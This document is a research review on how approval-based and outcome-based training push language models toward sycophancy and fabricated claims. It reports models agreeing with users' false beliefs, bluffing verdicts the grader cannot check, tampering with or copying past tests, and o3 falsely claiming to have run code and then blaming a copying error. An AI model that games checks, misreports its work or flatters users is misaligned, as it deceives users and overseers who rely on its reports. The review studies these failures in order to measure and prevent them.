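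This kind of bias favours whichever side the user is on. Raters who like to see users supported will reward one answer for a user on the left and the opposite answer for a user on the right, so a developer can't remove the bias by collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or spares the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing response is correct. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, the arrangement John Schulman suspected of causing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

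A reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what its raters liked, in which case more data from the same raters won't remove the bias. A correctness check should not have this bias. If a test suite scored agreement with a false belief above a correction, the test suite would be wrong and someone could fix it.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is a penalty on agreeing responses. In the 20% example, a penalty of exactly 1 unit cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 20%. To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect agreement reliably, including implicit agreement, and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

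### What early preference data rewarded

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024, first released in October 2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices. It predicted unseen choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

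Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response won, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. All the effects were small, and no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

A six-point advantage can still matter when the pressure is high. If raters choose the agreeing response 56% of the time, the reward gap is 0.24 units. At a pressure of 1, that gap raises agreement from 20% to only 24%. At a pressure of 4, it raises agreement to about 40%, which is about what a one-unit gap would produce at a pressure of 1. The raters' choices alone are therefore not enough to predict how sycophantic the trained model will be.

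Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and produced a persuasive response supporting each. The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above a brief correction 95% of the time. But the brief corrections were remarks like "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", which would annoy most people. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, though for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

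Crowdworkers similarly preferred the explained correction in general, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, the falsehood had probably convinced them. Having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses would not prevent that error.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to whether users liked a text, and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed too. But when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from another model, the selected responses were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adapt factual answers to users' guesses.

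The reward model made less sycophantic choices when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. It could evidently identify many of the truthful responses, but it gave truthfulness too little weight when the user had not asked for it.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, a similar share for all three reward models.

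These reward models therefore scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts. Whether training increases sycophancy overall depends on how much more reward agreement earns on some prompts, how much more correction earns on the others, and how unsure the starting model is. In best-of-N sampling, choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement earned more and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from.

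The estimate of 30–40% is less certain than the direction of the effect. The researchers told the model to support the user in one set of responses and to put accuracy first in the other, which probably changed the tone as well as the content. Some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for encouraging language.

Better reward models have not solved the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that sycophancy persisted in five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They tried to remove several biases by deleting the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to each one. This reduced biases related to length, answer position and expressions of doubt, but sycophancy was hard to remove this way. They think this is because sycophancy depends on context and is entangled with signs of real quality.

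The bias against expressed doubt also matters for fabrication. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer included such a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training an AI model with such a reward model would encourage it to guess confidently, even when the user had expressed no opinion.

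Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the judgments of Google's Gemma, which was instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model is a weighted sum of readable criteria, a developer can see the error and force the weight to be negative.

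Sycophancy can also enter preference training without any rater favouring it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the choice of teacher model, which generates the responses for the preference data. The study measures how often a trained model abandons correct answers to exam questions when a user objects, and finds that this tendency can spread through data on neutral subjects. A developer who checked only whether raters preferred agreement would miss this source of sycophancy.

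### The GPT-4o update

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the clearest case of approval-based training making a widely used product sycophantic. OpenAI added the reward based on users' clicks and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

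This explanation fits the mathematics, because the difference in combined reward between correcting a user and agreeing with them is the weighted sum of the differences in each signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores correction 1 unit higher than agreement, and the clicks score agreement 2 units higher than correction. With weights of 0.8 for the main signal and 0.2 for the clicks, the combined reward favours correction by 0.4 units. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it favours agreement by 0.2 units. A developer can therefore switch training from favouring correction to favouring agreement by changing only the weights.

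OpenAI's tests missed the change. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. These trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the new reward used, so a model trained on them was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

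OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users go well.

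These accounts are plausible, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the reward from clicks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward and how much came from the other changes.

### Who rates, and what they rate

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta applied their grader, which separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement, to three preference datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, which is meant to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries choose among four responses. The grader also rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

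The first three columns of the table show how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column shows how often only the preferred response agreed inappropriately, minus how often only the rejected one did. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Inappropriate agreement |
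|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

Raters preferred agreement on average, but the user was often right in those cases. Their preference for inappropriate agreement was much smaller, and almost absent in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked inappropriate pushback. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 4.1 points less likely to contain it, a gap about twice the size of the preference for inappropriate agreement.

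These findings are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues, who used one of the same datasets. Their regression measured whether a response matched the user's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were true. But the new results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery.

Rewarding agreement might teach a model sycophancy even when the agreement is justified. The proofs by Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern of choices on each prompt. A real reward model has limited data and must generalize from one prompt to another. If most of its data shows raters rewarding agreement with valid claims, it may learn that agreement is good in general and then reward agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the three datasets.

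The largest differences in the table are for users who are wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with them by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response. The voters were real users expressing their own preferences, so the result fits the conjecture that people are poor judges of answers to their own prompts. It doesn't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in questions, models and instructions to raters.

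Chatbot Arena's voters tended to prefer the less agreeable response, by 3.5 points, when a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism. The preference for agreement was stronger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but weaker in hh-rlhf (2.9 versus 12.5).

The reweighting formula is still correct for a reward learned from any of these groups, but the gap that goes into it can be large, negligible or negative, depending on who is rating and what they are rating. Approval-based training is therefore likely to produce sycophancy in some cases, such as when it uses the votes of people who want support in a quarrel, but it does not have to.

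The smaller gaps also depend on the grader. The default grader flagged 42.1% of responses as inappropriate agreement, but another flagged 30.6% of the same responses. Preferred responses were more agreeable on average in every dataset with all three graders the researchers tried, so the direction of the gaps is more certain than their exact sizes.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the grader. They chose 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

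The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on each of the 40 rubrics, using GRPO with a language model as judge. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on rubrics that emphasized the values agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.88% of test cases, 2.95 points more than the models trained on the opposing rubrics (36.93%). A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%. Supportiveness had the largest effect, a difference of 5.98 points between its two rubrics.

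The average difference grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. This roughly matches the reweighting formula, since longer training lets the model move further towards high-scoring responses. The difference might have kept growing with more training.

The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often rubrics do so in practice. The researchers had picked the 20 values because a judge that prioritized them tended to prefer sycophantic responses. When they repeated the training with 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing some values, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing others, such as intellectual objectivity, reduced it.

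No person rated a response during this training. The judge's instructions were enough to make the model agree more or less often, which supports the view that sycophancy follows from what the grader rewards, whether or not the grader is human.

### User profiles

The largest effect in the Meta study involved no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph user profile directly before it. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, more than twice the difference between the opposing rubrics. Inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

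Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect also weakened as more text separated the two. With about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding between them, inappropriate agreement was only 2.42 points higher than without a profile. The users were synthetic, with clearer and more uniform preferences than real people have, so the effect on real users is probably smaller.

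In the Meta study, GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 28% without a user profile to about 46% with one. A test without personal information can therefore badly underestimate sycophancy in a chatbot that remembers its users. OpenAI had noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Approval-based training may have taught the models to respond to profiles this way, but the study can't show whether it did, because it changed the context and not the reward.

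## Why outcome rewards can favour invented results

A correctness check does not favour agreement, but most checks give no credit for admitting ignorance, and some reward claims they cannot verify. In either case, an invented result can earn a higher average reward than an honest response.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

Under the most common scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point and every other response, including "I don't know", earns 0. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

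A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model is right with probability $q$, answering earns on average

$$q - L(1-q)$$

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if $q > L/(1+L)$. The model should answer if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1 point, more than 75% sure when it is 3, and more than 90% sure when it is 9. At a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

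Few benchmarks have such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Right-or-wrong scoring can make a more reliable model look worse. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

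The same paper tested a simple precaution on four frontier models, answering each question twice and abstaining if the answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from roughly 44% to 14% of the questions, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who compares methods by accuracy would therefore reject the precaution, while one who deducts a point for each error would adopt it because it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The models remained overconfident even when told about the penalty. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering.

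This argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly, through developers' choices of methods and models. RLVR is more direct because it often uses the same scoring rule as the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding only correctness often makes a model's confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problem. It proposes having the model state its confidence, then subtracting from the correctness reward the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with a 30% chance of being right then earns −0.4 on average if it claims to be certain and 0.09 if it says 30%, so it is still rewarded for guessing but penalised for overstating its confidence.

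Right-or-wrong scoring does not by itself reward that pretence. A program that compares only the final answer with the known one gives "30 September, but I'm guessing" the same point as a flat "30 September". This encourages the model to answer when it doesn't know, but neither rewards nor penalises it for admitting that it is guessing. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, however, scored flat wrong answers higher than hedged ones. A confidently invented date could therefore come from both kinds of training, because outcome rewards encourage guessing and approval rewards encourage sounding certain.

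### A reward for claims that no test can confirm

A guess can fail the grader's check, but some false claims carry no such risk because the grader can't check them. For example, a test can show that a program is wrong, but passing a set of tests doesn't show that the program is right on every input.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when reinforcement learning teaches a model to make such claims. In their code task, the model reads a short Python function and its specification, then answers CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. One function should return a given term of an arithmetic progression, but a planted bug makes it multiply the common difference by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth term is 9 but the buggy function returns 7, so this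 input is a valid counterexample.

An answer of CORRECT gets a reward of $b$ without any code being run. An answer of BUGGY gets $r$ if its counterexample works and nothing if it fails. Half of the functions are buggy. Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff that always earns $b$, while trying to show the bug earns $r$ only if the attempt succeeds. Bottman and Oblomkov had a failing test for each buggy function, so they could have checked the CORRECT answers. They deliberately left those answers unchecked so that each buggy function would represent one whose bug the tests miss.

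GRPO reinforces answers that earn more than their group's average. Suppose the model gives eight answers about one buggy program. Four are bluffs and four are attempts. Three of the attempts succeed and earn 1, so the attempts average 0.75.

- If $b$ is 0.9, the group's average is 0.825. Bluffs are 0.075 above it and attempts on average 0.075 below it, so training makes the model bluff more.
- If $b$ is 0.5, the average is 0.625. Attempts are on average 0.125 above it and bluffs 0.125 below it, so training makes the model look for the bug more.

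More generally, let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$, so every group that contains both favours attempts when $pr/b$ is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. This predicts that honesty survives training if the ratio is above 1, with $p$ measured before reinforcement learning starts. The prediction assumes that GRPO only subtracts the group's average reward, as it did in these experiments. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation, which moves the threshold.

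### Testing the threshold

Most of the experiments used a logic task in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, because it allows exact checking and unlimited examples. The model has to say whether a goal follows from the given facts. It can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, $b$ for DERIVABLE without one, and $r$ for UNDERIVABLE with a valid list. A model that answers DERIVABLE when the goal is underivable is bluffing, as is one that calls a buggy program correct.

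In a third task, on grade-school maths, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored $-\lambda$. Abstaining is the safe response here, so the dishonest behaviour is claiming not to know how to solve problems the model could solve. The model is predicted to abstain when $\lambda$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of answering correctly. This is the rule from Kalai and colleagues in another form. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so a penalty above about 2.3 should lead it to abstain on every problem.

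The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Bottman and Oblomkov counted a run as having survived if honesty ended at 60% or more, and as having collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. For the logic and code tasks, honesty is the share of underivable goals or buggy programs that the model identifies. For maths, it is the share of problems the model answers. "Sharpened" models first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists. The last two columns give the ratio closest to the threshold at which every run collapsed, and the closest at which every run survived.

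| Task and model | $p$ before training | Collapsed at $pr/b$ of | Survived at $pr/b$ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

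No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse. This is good evidence for a prediction with no fitted constants, although most of these figures each come from a single run and the range for code is wide. The same payoffs can also have opposite effects on a weaker and a stronger model. With $r$ at 1.39 times $b$, the ordinary model for three-step proofs survived in none of three runs, but its sharpened version survived in all three.

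### How better attempts can reverse a collapse

Honesty recovered in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because the success rate $p$ does not stay fixed. A checker rewards an attempt only if it works, so the model gets better at its attempts. Meanwhile, bluffs still receive more reward, and attempts become rarer. Honesty recovers if $p$ rises far enough before the model stops trying, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call it a race.

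They tested this explanation with a control they call the lottery. It gives the honest verdict a reward of $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the attempt is valid. The lottery and the checker give the same average reward at the start, but only the checker rewards improvement.

With two-step proofs and a ratio of 0.95, bluffs earned 0.60 and attempts initially averaged 0.57. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the average for attempts to 0.64. All four lottery runs ended with honesty at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived, two collapsed and two were undecided.

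Bottman and Oblomkov also built a model of the race and used it to record a prediction before one set of runs had finished. For three-step proofs at a ratio of 0.92, they predicted that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving, but that these runs would still stay more honest than the lottery runs. None of the three survived, but they ended at 20–47% honesty, against 0–0.2% for the lottery runs. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. At a ratio of 0.93 with two-step proofs, two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, but only one survived.

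### The early dip and the ceiling

Runs slightly above a ratio of 1 should become more honest from the start, but they first become less honest. The reason is that the model also trains on correct programs, where CORRECT is the right answer. As it learns to say CORRECT about those, it also says it more often about buggy ones. With this effect included, a training step raises honesty when

$$\tilde p\,r - b > s\,c\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

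Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, since a group with only one verdict provides no comparison between the two. The left side is how much more reward an attempt gets than a bluff, and the right side is the pull from correct programs. The pull depends on how mixed the model's verdicts still are on correct programs ($W_o$) and on buggy ones ($W_t$). A program counts for 0.25 if the model calls it buggy half the time, 0.09 if it does so nine times in ten, and 0 if it always or never does. The remaining terms are $c$, how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on correct programs, and $s$, how strongly an update on correct programs carries over to buggy ones. The formula is an approximation for a single small step and replaces the interactions between individual programs with averages.

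As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the pull fades. On the logic task with two-step proofs, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94% at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then recovered to 94–98%. With three-step proofs and a ratio of 1.07, it fell further, from about 94% to 56–57% in two runs, which ended at 71% and 77%. It fell furthest on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen2.5-Coder identified dropped from 66% to zero, and had recovered only to 39% when training ended at step 100. A developer who stopped such a run at its lowest point would have a model that calls every buggy program correct, even though the reward favours honesty in the long run.

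Training only on buggy programs removed the dip, but the model then called everything buggy. After 30 steps it recognized none of the correct programs as correct, compared with 80% before training.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar effect. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that, above a ratio of about 2.2, the reward would also push models to call correct programs BUGGY. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%. Their honesty scores at that ratio were high, at 93% and 87%, because the score only counts buggy programs. The reward had partly replaced false claims that buggy programs were correct with false claims that correct programs were buggy.

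### Generous, then cut

Because of this race, a developer may be able to train a model with a reward that would normally make it bluff. The developer first sets a high reward for attempts that pass the check, so that the success rate rises and the other examples have less influence. The developer then lowers the reward once the success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower level.

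In one run with two-step proofs, training for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3 and then cutting it to 0.95 (using the original success rate) kept the model 89–99% honest. With three-step proofs, Bottman and Oblomkov used sharpening as the generous phase. Three runs then stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, while models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4–15%. When a lottery replaced the checker during the generous phase for two-step proofs, honesty dipped to 29% after the cut but ended at 83%. This schedule has been tried only a few times, but in these runs checking during the generous phase prevented the dip.

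### What collapsed models still represent

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a model that calls underivable goals derivable can still tell the two apart. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, which they fitted before reinforcement learning and did not adjust afterwards. In ten collapsed models for two-step proofs, the probe still scored a random derivable goal higher than a random underivable one 92–99% of the time.

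However, the scores of underivable goals had moved towards those of derivable ones. With its original cutoff, the probe classed 55–98% of underivable goals as derivable, in line with the model's false answers. The results therefore show that the models still contained the information needed to answer honestly, but not that they believed the right answer while stating the wrong one, which MASK's definition of lying requires. "Bluffing" is a reasonable name for the behaviour, but the evidence for knowing deception is weaker than the name suggests.

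These experiments show that an outcome reward can cause false claims, because the models' claims changed when the researchers changed the rewards. But the researchers also built in the gap that taught the models to bluff, by rewarding verdicts that were not checked. When they rewarded only valid proofs and lists, the logic models stayed 90–99.5% honest. How often real training teaches models to bluff therefore depends on how often real checks have such gaps.

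### Test suites that accept wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) starts from an audit of two public code benchmarks, which found that the tests for 25–28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. A suite with too few tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out over training as random grading mistakes would.

Zhang tested what this does to a model by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, using two versions of the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data.

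The leaky tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but barely affected the models' ability. On new tasks, models trained with the larger test suite solved 0.20 points more than those trained with the leaky tests. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible effect.

Still, the original tests did let wrong programs through. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed them but failed the larger suite, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Rewarded programs failed the larger suite 45.9% of the time on tasks that an audit before training had flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on clean tasks.

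Such programs should have become more common if the model had been learning to exploit the leaks, but their share of rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. A preregistered extension to 800 steps with two other models also found no growth. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the leaky tests seem to have let existing errors through without teaching the models to produce more of them.

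The way GRPO compares answers helps explain this. When a right program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. All the reinforcement goes to wrong programs only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups where at least one program passed.

Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to bluff and Zhang's did not. Both experiments used GRPO on small models and drew on the same collection of programming tasks, but their rewards were very different. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, answering CORRECT was rewarded on every buggy program, so a model could always give the same answer. To exploit a weak test suite, a model has to write a program whose errors that particular task's tests miss, and a correct program earns the same reward. Both papers cite a theory by Rad and colleagues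 (2026), in which errors spread only if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, which a weak test suite is far from doing.

Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. According to Zhang's review of earlier work, training sometimes collapsed when other researchers planted systematic grading errors in arithmetic tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes agents that can search the web and edit files, which gives them more ways to pass a test without solving the problem. Attempts passed 72.34% of the time when the agent retrieved an existing solution and 41.47% of the time when it tampered with the testing program, compared with 59.99% overall. An outcome reward would therefore tend to reinforce copying and discourage that kind of tampering. After the team added a filter for poor tasks and a monitor for the agent's behaviour, the share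 of problems that agents solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on three benchmarks, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Neither study measured what the models said about their work. A wrong program that passes is an error, and a copied solution is reward hacking. They become fabrication only if the model presents the program as verified or the solution as its own.

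### Reports that the reward does not cover

The Qwen Team points out that the tests for a coding agent usually examine only the final state of the code. The agent's closing message, which tells the user what it did, therefore doesn't affect the reward. An agent whose code passes gets the same reward whether it admits that it ran no tests or falsely claims that it ran them all.

GRPO reinforces every token in a successful attempt, whether the agent's report is honest or false. Suppose an agent has finished some code that will pass, and it would write a false report 30% of the time and an honest one 70% of the time. Both reports receive the same positive value, so over many samples their effects cancel out and the rate of false reports stays at 30%. The same is true of code that fails. A reward that ignores the report therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to report honestly or falsely,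 and it leaves the model's existing habits uncorrected.

Outcome-based training can still affect reports less directly, for example through claims the model makes while it is working. If a model writes out what a piece of code would print, as though it had run the code, the imagined output may help it reach the right answer. The reward then favours the pretence because it contributed to the result.

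Habits can also carry over between tasks. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, updates on derivable goals changed the model's verdict on underivable goals almost as much as updates on underivable goals did. A model that learns to declare success where doing so earns a reward might also declare it elsewhere. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment measured only two closely related kinds of example within one task.

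The pressure is more direct when the grader sees the report but not the work. Halstead and Westover describe a user who asks a model to follow a particular procedure. A reward model that sees only the output can't detect whether the model followed it, so, other things being equal, it will give the highest score to a response that claims to have done so. Lying is riskier when skipping the procedure might lead to a wrong answer, because admitting uncertainty would then reduce the penalty. Their example uses code for prime factorization. OpenAI's o3-mini lied about its reasoning more often when they added a comment saying that the input number was prime, which revealed what the full procedure would find.

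The grader in this argument is a reward model, so the incentive to lie comes from approval-based training or from a rubric judge in the same position. A program that checks only the answer would give no credit for the lie. This counts against the claim that outcome-based training mainly increases false claims of success. The incentive to lie about work is clearest when a grader judges the model's account without seeing the record of the work, as many approval-based graders do.

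Developers can also grade the report separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that a model may take a shortcut and still produce output that looks correct. It describes an early method for training models to report when they have done this.

### Transluce and o3

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published the best-known investigation of o3's false claims, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Its researchers tested a version of o3 that could not run code. They collected more than 1,000 conversations, some written by people and some by AI agents looking for problems, and found that o3 often claimed to have run code anyway. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run the code on a laptop.

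In one conversation, a user asked OpenAI's o3 for a large prime number. The model gave one and said it had tested the number with a program, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 falsely blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that it had not run a program. Transluce found that false claims of having used code tools were also more common in OpenAI's other reasoning models than in its GPT models.

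Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Rewarding right answers might encourage blind guessing, as Kalai and colleagues later argued in detail. Pretending to use a code tool might improve accuracy on some training tasks and then mislead the model on others. Other hypotheses do not involve reward. For example, the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns when users asked about it.

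These hypotheses fit the mechanisms above, but the evidence for them is observational. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models that differed only in the payoffs the researchers set, and found that honesty collapsed under some payoffs and survived under others. Transluce studied a finished model, o3. The conversations show that o3 made false claims about its actions, but not which part of its training, if any, was responsible. The comparison with GPT models is suggestive, but those models differ from o3 in more than their rewards.

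OpenAI trained its reasoning models "with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", according to its system card for o3 and o4-mini, but it has not published the rewards. Outsiders do not know whether o3 was rewarded for abstaining, how heavily wrong answers were penalised, or whether any grader read its accounts of what it had done. They therefore cannot calculate a ratio for o3 like the one that predicted collapse in the small models. OpenAI has since reported that models reasoned more about grading and oversight as some of its reinforcement learning progressed, but that does not show that they invented actions to get a reward.

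o3's story about the laptop is especially hard to explain as a direct result of checking answers, because a program that compares a number with the right one doesn't reward a story about where the number came from. Training could still have made such stories more common if acting out a calculation helped o3 find answers, if a grader found the stories convincing, or if o3 had learned to vouch for its work on other tasks where this was rewarded. There is some evidence from small models that a habit can carry over between tasks in this way, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested any of the three explanations on o3.

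## At which training stage each behaviour appears

If approval-based training mainly raises sycophancy and outcome-based training mainly raises fabrication, sycophancy should increase when a model learns from preferences, and fabrication when it learns from checked results. Few developers release the checkpoints needed to test this. Those that do include the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Tülu 3 and the Olmo models, and Hugging Face, which makes SmolLM3. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 traced sycophancy through such checkpoints. The evidence on fabrication is more scattered, and nobody appears to have published measurements of both behaviours at the same checkpoints.

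### Sycophancy in three open recipes

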